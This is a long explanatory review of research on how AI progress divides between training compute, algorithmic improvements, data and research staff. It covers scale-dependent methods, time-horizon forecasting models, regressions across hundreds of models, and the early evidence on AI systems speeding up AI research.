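Epoch AI summarizes the comparisons as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The shares vary considerably between comparisons, and algorithms get a much smaller share when the later model also had more training images. A share estimated for one pair of models doesn't carry over to another pair, let alone to language models a decade later.

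The equation also assumes that a year of better algorithms multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small and large runs. Erdil and Besiroglu recognize that this might be wrong and cite an experiment in which Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as a 1989 image classifier. The transformer performed badly, although transformers now do very well at large scale.

### Reverting one improvement at a time

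*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tests for scale dependence directly by training language models. The team began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a working model to see how much depends on it. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss:

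| Component | Newer choice, compared with older one | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Pre-RMSNorm, compared with post-RMSNorm | 1.87x |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW, compared with SGD | 1.67x |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary, compared with sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Activation function, applied by each artificial neuron | SwiGLU, compared with GeLU | 1.17x |
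| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments over time | Three common schedules | Under 1.05x |

Each of these gains is under 2x, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. The team built a "Retro" transformer with four components reverted to early choices. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33x. In the comparison with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer was introduced in 2017, the measured gain was also smaller than the product, at 7.9x instead of 21.7x.

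Their explanation is that the parts of a model are suited to one another. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than an actual Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall depends on the analysis, since using individual training curves instead of fitted trends changes 1.33x to 2.7x and 7.9x to 5.9x.

The team took estimates for three more improvements from other studies. These are at most 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (which activate only a few parts of the network for each word), about 1.7x for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and at most 3x for better data. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 80x, far below the 22,000x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Small-scale experiments therefore leave most of the supposed progress unexplained.

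### The LSTM and the transformer at larger scale

The next experiments looked for improvements whose effect grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They tuned the learning rate across the range of sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A / Fᵃ

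F is training compute, A and a are constants for each design, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss, which no amount of compute would remove. If two designs have the same exponent a, one needs the same multiple of the other's compute at every target loss. The transformer had a larger exponent, so the LSTM needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute as the target gets harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 units of the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 units. Under this formula, those two ratios imply that each further 10% cut in the loss above the minimum multiplies the ratio by about 1.6.

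The modern and Retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the changes made since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested. Switching optimizers didn't change the exponent either.

The paper identifies one other scale-dependent change, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla rule was correct and calculated, without training models, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. The waste is small at the scales Kaplan's team studied and grows at larger ones, though it stays below 10x over much of the range developers use today.

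### Extending the curves to 2023

To estimate the effect of these changes on real models, the team extended the fitted curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023. The latest version of the paper reconstructs a total efficiency gain of 3,360x over an LSTM:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Older scaling rule to Chinchilla | 3.7x | 16% |
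| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Measured in logs, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x estimate. The team left out gains from data and text-cutting as too uncertain, but these could account for up to about 5x of the difference.

The headline total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has changed between versions. The first version gave 6,930x for 2023, which also appears in the 2026 conference abstract, and 21,400x for 2025. The measured gap at the harder target changed little, from 26x in the first version to 29x now, but the extrapolated gain from the LSTM to the early transformer fell from 725x to 352x. A small change in the fitted slopes can evidently halve the result at 2023 scale.

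The log shares change much less, staying around 90% in both versions, because halving a number in the thousands reduces its logarithm by less than a tenth. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the reconstruction is therefore more reliable than any of the totals.

### Fast progress against one baseline and none against another

When an improvement grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which method the analyst uses as the baseline. In the invented example, suppose the laboratory already has the new method and its only change over a year is to train with ten times the compute. Its efficiency gain over the old method rises from 4x to 158x, which looks like very fast algorithmic progress even though the laboratory has discovered nothing. If the analyst uses the new method as the baseline, the gain stays at 1x.

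The first version of the MIT paper gives a similar example for language models, using a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts designs, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain of these same models grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% rate will keep measuring progress against a design that nobody uses, which doesn't show how quickly laboratories will improve on the models they have.

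Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate how much progress would have happened without growth in compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 falls from 21,400x to 155x, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Even this slower progress comes mostly from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

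### How much the small runs can support

In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho finds the argument partly persuasive but gives several reasons for caution. The scaling experiments used 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP (under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs), while the conclusions concern models trained with up to 10²³. Over five or six orders of magnitude, the gap between the designs might stop widening, or widen faster. Ho says that Gundlach's team was short of compute, which is a good reason for running small experiments but doesn't make the extrapolation safer. The pace of 2.23x a year reconstructed in the paper's first version is also well below Ho's best guess of 10x, although he doubts that the two numbers measure the same thing.

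Another weak point is that researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. They cite the optimizer SGD, which people long thought much worse than Adam for transformers until a study found settings that nearly closed the gap. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs, but at least two other studies found little difference in scaling exponents between designs.

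Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a partly similar conclusion by a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute, then tested examples of both in nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. Combining any-scale improvements gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. This pattern fits the idea of scale dependence, but the runs were too small to show any of the compute-dependent methods beating the baseline.

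Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain from the training compute reported in the 2017 paper that introduced it. One transformer matched or beat a rival translation model while using 23 times less compute, and a larger one did about as well as another rival while using 52 times less. They therefore put the gain at 20x to 50x, compared with the 77x that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. These estimates are reasonably close, given that one comes from translation and the other from much smaller models predicting web text. However, Sanderson and colleagues attribute a large part of the progress in language models to any-scale improvements, which add little in the MIT reconstruction.

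Accounting for mixture of experts may instead raise the MIT estimate. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either study is right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88%.

Some methods lose their advantage with scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

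The MIT team ran no experiments on data, which could matter a great deal. *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with changes in training text from 2019 to 2025. Its finding that progress came mostly from data suggests that any account covering only model design and training procedure leaves out a large part of that progress, although the essay calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

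The MIT results also leave out post-training, and they end before reasoning models appeared. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward it. Small models also seem to stop improving earlier. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. But nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from such training changes with compute, and Forethought doubts that a clean experiment is currently possible.

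### When spending looks like algorithmic progress

Standard estimates tie algorithmic efficiency to the date, so a method whose advantage grows with compute will appear to improve every year as long as training runs keep growing. If a developer keeps the same design, increases compute about 4x a year, and measures its efficiency against an LSTM, the 63% figure implies that effective compute grows about 6.5x a year. Splitting that growth in logs attributes about a quarter of it to algorithms, even though only the size of the training runs changed.

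An LSTM with the same growing budget would have improved much more slowly, so the quarter depended on both the transformer and the spending. How to divide the credit depends on the question. Growth in compute explains why models kept improving between 2018 and 2023, since the transformer already existed at the start of that period. But explaining why models in 2023 were so much better than the LSTMs of 2016 also requires the invention of the transformer.

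A scale-dependent method can also make a change in spending look like a change in the pace of research. If the developer raises compute growth from 4x to 8x a year, its measured efficiency growth rises from 1.63x to about 2.1x, assuming the advantage keeps growing with compute at the same rate. An analyst would then credit about a quarter of the acceleration to algorithms, even though the larger budget caused all of it.

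This is a poor explanation of the 2024 acceleration for pre-training. The training compute behind the record-setting models grew slowly after GPT-4, so a fixed method whose advantage depends on scale should have shown slower efficiency gains. The explanation is more promising for post-training, where compute was growing quickly from a low base. If reasoning training helps only models that are already large and capable, some of its effect, like the extra 8 points in the example, is due to both the new method and the earlier spending that built those models.

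## How spending pays for better algorithms

Larger training runs make some existing methods more valuable. Spending may also produce new methods by funding experiments, staff and, increasingly, AI models that do research. If so, spending and algorithms are not competing explanations for changes in the pace of AI progress.

The essayist Gwern argued in a discussion of Epoch AI's study of image recognition that "'algorithmic' is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". He thinks ideas are plentiful and researchers need compute to find out which ones work. His example is the shortcut connections in ResNet, which he says people had invented by 1989 but couldn't make use of. A critic in the same discussion agreed that research uses a lot of compute but disagreed about how big the experiments have to be, arguing that the compute goes into many small runs, so a ban on very large ones would barely slow algorithmic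 progress.

### From compute growth to longer time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put a version of this view into equations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

H = f(A × F)

H is METR's 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, F is training compute, and f can be any smooth function. As in the earlier formula, the growth rate of H then equals an elasticity times the sum of the growth rates of F and A.

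Their next equation describes where A comes from. It is a standard model of innovation in economics, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, c is a constant, and λ measures how much more research an increase in experiments produces. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A turns this into a growth rate:

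growth in A = c × E^λ / A^β

If experiment compute grows steadily, this growth rate settles down. When A grows too fast, A^β on the bottom outpaces E^λ on the top and growth slows, and when A grows too slowly the reverse happens. The two balance when β times the growth in A equals λ times the growth in E, so

growth in A = (λ / β) × growth in E

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker think the settling takes only months while compute grows as fast as it does now, so they ignore it. They also assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate as research compute as a whole. Putting the pieces together:

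growth in H = elasticity × (1 + λ / β) × growth in research compute

Growth in H is strictly proportional to growth in research compute only if the elasticity stays constant. They infer that it does from two trends. METR's time horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and so, roughly, did OpenAI's research compute, which they reconstructed from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. If both rates were constant, the elasticity linking them was too, which makes f a power law. Their forecasts assume the same power law holds after 2025.

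They estimate the elasticity at 0.454, using families of models that differ mainly in compute, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.89. If research compute grew 4x a year, the time horizon would then grow 3.4x a year, doubling every 6.8 months, almost exactly METR's 207 days. If research compute grew only 2x a year, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

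With these numbers, an accounting split attributes 51% of the growth in effective compute to growth in training compute and 49% to better algorithms. But in the model, growth in experiment compute causes all of the algorithmic growth, so freezing research compute would eventually stop both sources of growth.

The same equations give another estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x. Dividing the horizon's growth by the elasticity gives the growth in effective compute, and subtracting the growth in training compute leaves the part due to algorithms. Unlike the older one of 3x, this estimate includes post-training, but its elasticity comes from only two families of models.

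### When the growth rates aren't constant

It is doubtful that both growth rates stayed constant, because growth in the time horizon seems to have sped up in 2024. If the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024, as Epoch AI found, research compute growth would have had to rise from 4x to about 7x a year to keep pace. There is no sign that it did at OpenAI, whose projected research budget for 2025 would have bought 2.7x to 3.6x as much compute as its 2024 budget.

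If growth in the horizon sped up and growth in research compute didn't, the elasticity or λ/β must have risen, and the argument for a constant elasticity fails. Reasoning training could have raised the elasticity. The comparison within model families is weak evidence that the elasticity instead falls as compute grows, but those models either predate the new methods or didn't use them.

The assumption that experiments and final runs grow in step is also shaky. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker show that the error from dropping it is proportional to

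(experiments' share − (λ / β) × final runs' share) × (growth in F − growth in E)

and they argue that either bracket could plausibly be close to zero. With final runs at a tenth of research compute, the share they use elsewhere in the paper, the first bracket is about 0.8. So the error is small only if the two kinds of compute grow at nearly the same rate, and between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 they almost certainly didn't. Had training compute stayed flat while experiments grew 4x a year, the horizon would have grown 1.8x a year, about half as fast in logs as with both growing. The measured trend went the other way.

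This means a formula fitted to a steady trend can't explain a break in that trend without some extra cause. The idea that more compute leads to better algorithms could still be right.

### Research staff

The basic model leaves people out entirely. It assumes that compute limits research and that neither human nor AI labour does, which also rules out a "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement in algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add researchers, L, as a second input:

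growth in A = (λ / β) × ((1 − α) × growth in E + α × growth in L)

where α is the weight on staff. They take α as 0.67 at OpenAI and staff growth as 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, which they treat as a minor correction.

Staff account for more of the growth in the time horizon if laboratories hired faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. Under the formula, with compute growing 4x a year, staff account for 14% of the growth in the time horizon if headcount grows 1.6x a year, and 28% if it grows 3x. Headcount is a crude measure because it includes people in sales and administration.

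A harder problem is that α is nearly impossible to estimate from past growth. Laboratories pay for chips and people out of the same rising budgets, so both have grown quickly together. If they grow at exactly the same rate, the weights drop out of the formula, as this example with a λ/β of 0.95 shows:

| Weight on staff (α) | Efficiency growth if compute and staff both grow 3x a year | Efficiency growth if compute grows 3x and hiring stops |
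|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8x | 2.6x |
| 0.67 | 2.8x | 1.4x |
| 0.9 | 2.8x | 1.1x |

The middle column alone is not enough to tell whether staff contribute almost nothing or almost everything. Observing the case in the last column would settle the question, but no leading laboratory has stopped hiring while its compute kept growing.

To get around this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using each input's share of spending as its weight. The two are equal if a laboratory spends its budget well, shifting money between chips and people until an extra dollar does equal good on either. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. That would put α near 0.33, half the figure for OpenAI, although the salary estimate covers developing particular models, not research in general. An attempt to use changes in relative prices to estimate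 how easily laboratories can substitute staff for experiments was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What published innovations cost

Published papers give more direct evidence on how much compute an idea needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, it totals the compute used in the original paper's experiments and records the speed of the hardware.

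Some of the innovations took very little compute to develop. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. At the 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, repeating them would cost about $75. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, though some required a lot of hardware to test. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, required hardware with a combined speed of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, equivalent to roughly 50 H100s.

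The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation grew 2.53x a year (interval 1.86x to 3.38x), excluding innovations that needed almost none. That is about half the 5x annual growth in frontier training compute. Barnett estimates that performance per dollar improved about 1.3x a year, so researchers roughly doubled their compute spending per innovation annually.

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half, as would a cap equal to the speed of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although by 2028 the typical innovation might need 10²⁴ FLOP.

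This evidence against Gwern's view is weaker than it looks, because the method counts only successes. Papers report the experiments that worked, and a laboratory may have run hundreds that didn't. For that reason, and because later papers often had to confirm that an idea still worked at larger scale, Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers actually used. The ideas could have required less than his figures, since researchers short of compute would have been more careful with it. He also had no access to closed laboratories, and he left out post-training, where much recent progress happened.

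Ideas that are cheap to develop can also need expensive runs before they help much. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, whose final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B. The innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because budgets were growing. Researchers have little reason to look for methods that only help at a scale they can't afford, and they couldn't test them anyway. If compute stopped growing, research might shift towards methods that suit small runs. Spending would then affect which algorithms people discover as well as how many.

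### A laboratory with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 calculation with a modified AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might automate itself, estimates how much losing compute would slow a laboratory. It compares two laboratories that have reached the same capability and whose compute then stops growing. One keeps all its research compute, while the other loses 90%, spread evenly over experiments, automated researchers and training runs. In the simulation, the laboratory that loses compute takes about six times as long to reach any later level of capability, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

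The answer falls short of ten because the smaller laboratory can partly make up for missing compute with better software. In simplified form, the slowdown N is

N = (m × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

where m is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is enormous, software can't make up for anything and N is 10. If β is close to zero, software improves so easily that only the loss of research effort matters, and N is m. As an illustration, take m = 4 and β = 1, which gives a slowdown of 6.3. If algorithms came free of compute, so that the cut left research untouched and m were 1, the slowdown would be only 3.2.

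The result depends on guesses. The estimate of how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, and the largest uncertainty is the present rate of software progress. The calculation also treats training as one continuous run that never restarts, which favours the smaller laboratory. It is still more useful than a share of past progress, because it compares two worlds that differ only in compute.

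### AI systems as researchers

AI models now do some of the research, which adds another way for spending to buy algorithms. A laboratory can use its chips to run copies of its own models as programmers and experimenters. Most of the evidence on how much this helps comes from the people and companies doing it, as Cunningham and colleagues' summary makes clear:

| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
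|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | The workers themselves, in a METR survey |
| Productivity gain from Claude among Anthropic staff | About 4x | The staff themselves, in an Anthropic publication |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8x | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI coders, over six months to July 2026 | 100-fold rise | OpenAI |

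None of these measures research progress. More lines of code may not mean better models, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely too high. The rising trend is more believable than any single number.

Anthropic also checks whether AI has changed the pace of its own work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, says the company's measures show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration." To meet that standard, the pace would have to double and stay doubled because of AI, so a doubling caused by new staff or new chips wouldn't count. The company also judged that the model was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and reported that outside testing agreed. In July, Anthropic had likewise found that Claude Opus 5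 fell short of its threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

The finding is Anthropic's own, and the evidence needed to check the attribution is mostly private. Anthropic gave METR a nonpublic document with some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, for use in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check on the company's February 2026 risk report. The judgement also goes out of date quickly. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly objects to how the model's system card handles one of the risks from autonomous AI.

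Research can less than double even when staff become 4x as productive, because staff are only one input. If staff have a weight of a third, quadrupling their productivity multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With a weight of two thirds, it multiplies effort by about 2.5. So if research has less than doubled, either staff have a fairly low weight, the 4x figure is too high, or the gain hasn't yet fully affected the pace of development.

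### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI that improves AI research creates a feedback loop, and a strong enough loop would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how strong the loop would have to be. Their reasoning follows a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency around it:

1. The gain raises the ECI by about 0.065 points, judging by how the index has risen with training compute.
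2. Each extra ECI point makes research more productive by some unknown percentage.
3. In the long run, 1% more research effort raises efficiency by about 1%, because both have grown roughly 3x a year.

The loop sustains itself if the original 1% leads to at least another 1%, which requires each ECI point to add about 15% to research effort.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Early that year, studies had not shown that AI sped engineers up, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. If the speedup grew from nothing to the self-reported 4x over those 16 points, it rose by 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a nearly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

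A loop below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually brings a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. With the METR survey's upper figure of 2x instead of 4x, the total is about 1.4%. AI research could therefore be amplifying every other cause of progress by a useful amount today. It is unlikely to have started the 2024 acceleration, because the gains were still hard to detect a year later.

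The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use 3x a year, an estimate for pre-training only. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, each extra 1% of research effort would bring about 2.1% more efficiency, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The self-reported 4x would then exceed the threshold, but the METR figure of 2x, at about 4% a point, would not. However, research effort has probably grown faster than 3x a year since laboratories began running so many AI coders, which would raise the threshold again.

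AI research may also run out of easy gains. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of nanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

The 15% threshold also assumes that compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that spending revenue from better models on more chips and data creates economic loops that can accelerate progress even when the research loop alone is too weak to do so. They have not yet estimated how strong the economic loops are.

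## Comparing laboratories with different budgets

Within one laboratory, spending usually rises as methods improve, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing laboratories that spend different amounts in the same year is another way to study the effect of spending. But laboratories also use different methods, so the simplest comparison to start with is between models from one laboratory that differ mainly in compute.

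### One family in several sizes

Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute on capability from the Llama generations, which are families of this kind. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families to test its assumption that the time horizon is a power law of compute. If the assumption is right, the log of the horizon rises in a straight line with the log of compute, with the same slope for both families.

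Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted

log(time horizon) = constant + β × log(training compute)

to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark and one slope β for all of them. The constants absorb differences in the families' methods. The shared slope explained 0.906 of the variation that remained. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

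The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained its Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, so the amount of text per parameter fell as the models grew. Developers of the models in METR's sample probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To correct for this, the team used the Chinchilla formula to predict each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could reach that loss with the best balance of size and text. Using this adjusted compute, the shared-slope fit explained 94.9% of the variation and gave the elasticity of 0.454 used earlier, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

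A curve that bends fits a little better still, at 0.972, and implies that each tenfold increase in compute yields less than the one before. With this curve, the team forecasts that slower compute growth would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

Comparing models within a family measures the effect of compute when methods stay the same. It can't measure the full effect of a larger budget, because laboratories spend part of their budgets on better methods, and every model in a family shares those methods.

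### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. They fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(c) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

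where y is the score as a fraction and c is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × amount of training text. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches out scores near 0% and 100% so that a straight line can fit. The date effect has one value for each of three periods. The developer effect has one value for each of ten major developers and for small, medium and large groups of the rest. The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

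The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. This slope also converts the other effects into compute. An effect of size δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ / β)

The effect for the last period, compared with the first, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a model from late 2024 or early 2025 needed 7.5 times less compute than one from the first period to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by roughly 3.5x a year, close to the older estimate of 3x.

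The effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last period. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the whole shared gain had arrived by the middle of 2024. The standard errors, 0.18 and 0.13, are too large to support that conclusion firmly, but there is no sign in these data that shared methods started improving faster in 2024.

By the same conversion, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rises to 11x and the gap between models to 186x.

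Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores, attributing 32% to compute, about 21% to date and developer together, and the remaining 47% to the model effect. Among major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%. Part of the unexplained variation probably comes from how the team counted compute. They traced 770 models on a public leaderboard to 211 base models and assigned each adapted version its base model's amount of training text. Two versions of one base model can score quite differently, and compute can't explain the difference.

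Methods matter much more away from the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2, the first model from a major developer to score above 15%, used about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with about one-fiftieth of the compute. In log-odds, the smaller run lowered the score by 1.4, while newer shared methods raised it by 0.7 and the change of developer raised it by 0.8.

### Three different shares

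At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues credit training compute with 80% to 90% of performance. They base this on the best-scoring model in their data from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of a level, which are different from shares of the variation between models and from shares of growth:

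| What the share divides | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|
| Variation in scores across all 809 models | 32% |
| Level of Llama 2 70B's score | 77% |
| Level of GPT-4.5's score | 88% |
| Growth from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | About 115% |

The share of variation that compute explains depends on how much the models differ in compute. If every laboratory had used the same amount, compute would explain none of the variation, however much it contributed to each score. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th.

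Compute's share of a model's score depends on where the count of compute starts, and a logarithmic scale has no natural starting point. Given the regression's coefficients, the published shares of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5 fit a count that starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the same regression and scores, starting at 10²² FLOP would reduce those shares to 52% and 81%.

The share of growth avoids this problem, because the starting point cancels when one level is subtracted from the other. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The first column of figures below is from Mertens and colleagues. The other two are rough recalculations:

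| Component | As published | GPT-4.5 at 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Same, with coefficients for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published column, compute contributes more than the whole gain. The model effect offsets the excess. GPT-4.5 scored much lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute, while Llama 2 70B scored higher than predicted for a Meta model. Because some components are negative, "compute explains 115%" doesn't mean that the other causes contributed nothing. Without the model effect, compute would make up about three quarters of the positive contributions.

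### Two models and an estimate of compute

The published column lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, which is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's ranges for the run go up to 100,000 H100 chips and 165 days, which would give only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP even if every chip ran at its theoretical peak speed throughout. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. At that rate, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 800,000 chips, about twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2024.

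The earlier illustrative figure for GPT-4.5 was 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 21 times lower. With that figure, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9, which is about 74% of the gain, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

The result also depends on the slope. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the regression to the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, they got a slope of 0.467 instead of 0.789. If this is the right slope at the frontier, compute accounts for about 44% of the gain. The shared improvement in methods would then be equivalent to about 51x as much compute instead of 7.5x, because matching each unit of log-odds takes more compute at a lower slope. This assumes that Llama 2 70B belongs with the larger models. Both recalculations also keep the regression's other coefficients fixed, although corrected compute figures would change them.

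For closed models, the team relied partly on the Models Table, a public list that the analyst Alan D. Thompson compiles. Thompson (2026) says he combines evidence from prices, chip supply, benchmark scores and private contacts with laboratories. His estimates of size can be very good, and his figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 matched what Elon Musk later disclosed. But he bases his estimate of the amount of training text on his parameter estimate. If the parameter estimate is double the true number, the text estimate may well be double too, which would make the compute estimate, proportional to their product, four times the true value.

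MMLU-Pro is one of the benchmarks Thompson uses, so part of the fit is circular for closed models. Most of the 809 models are open and don't have this problem, but the frontier result depends on two models, and one of them, GPT-4.5, is closed.

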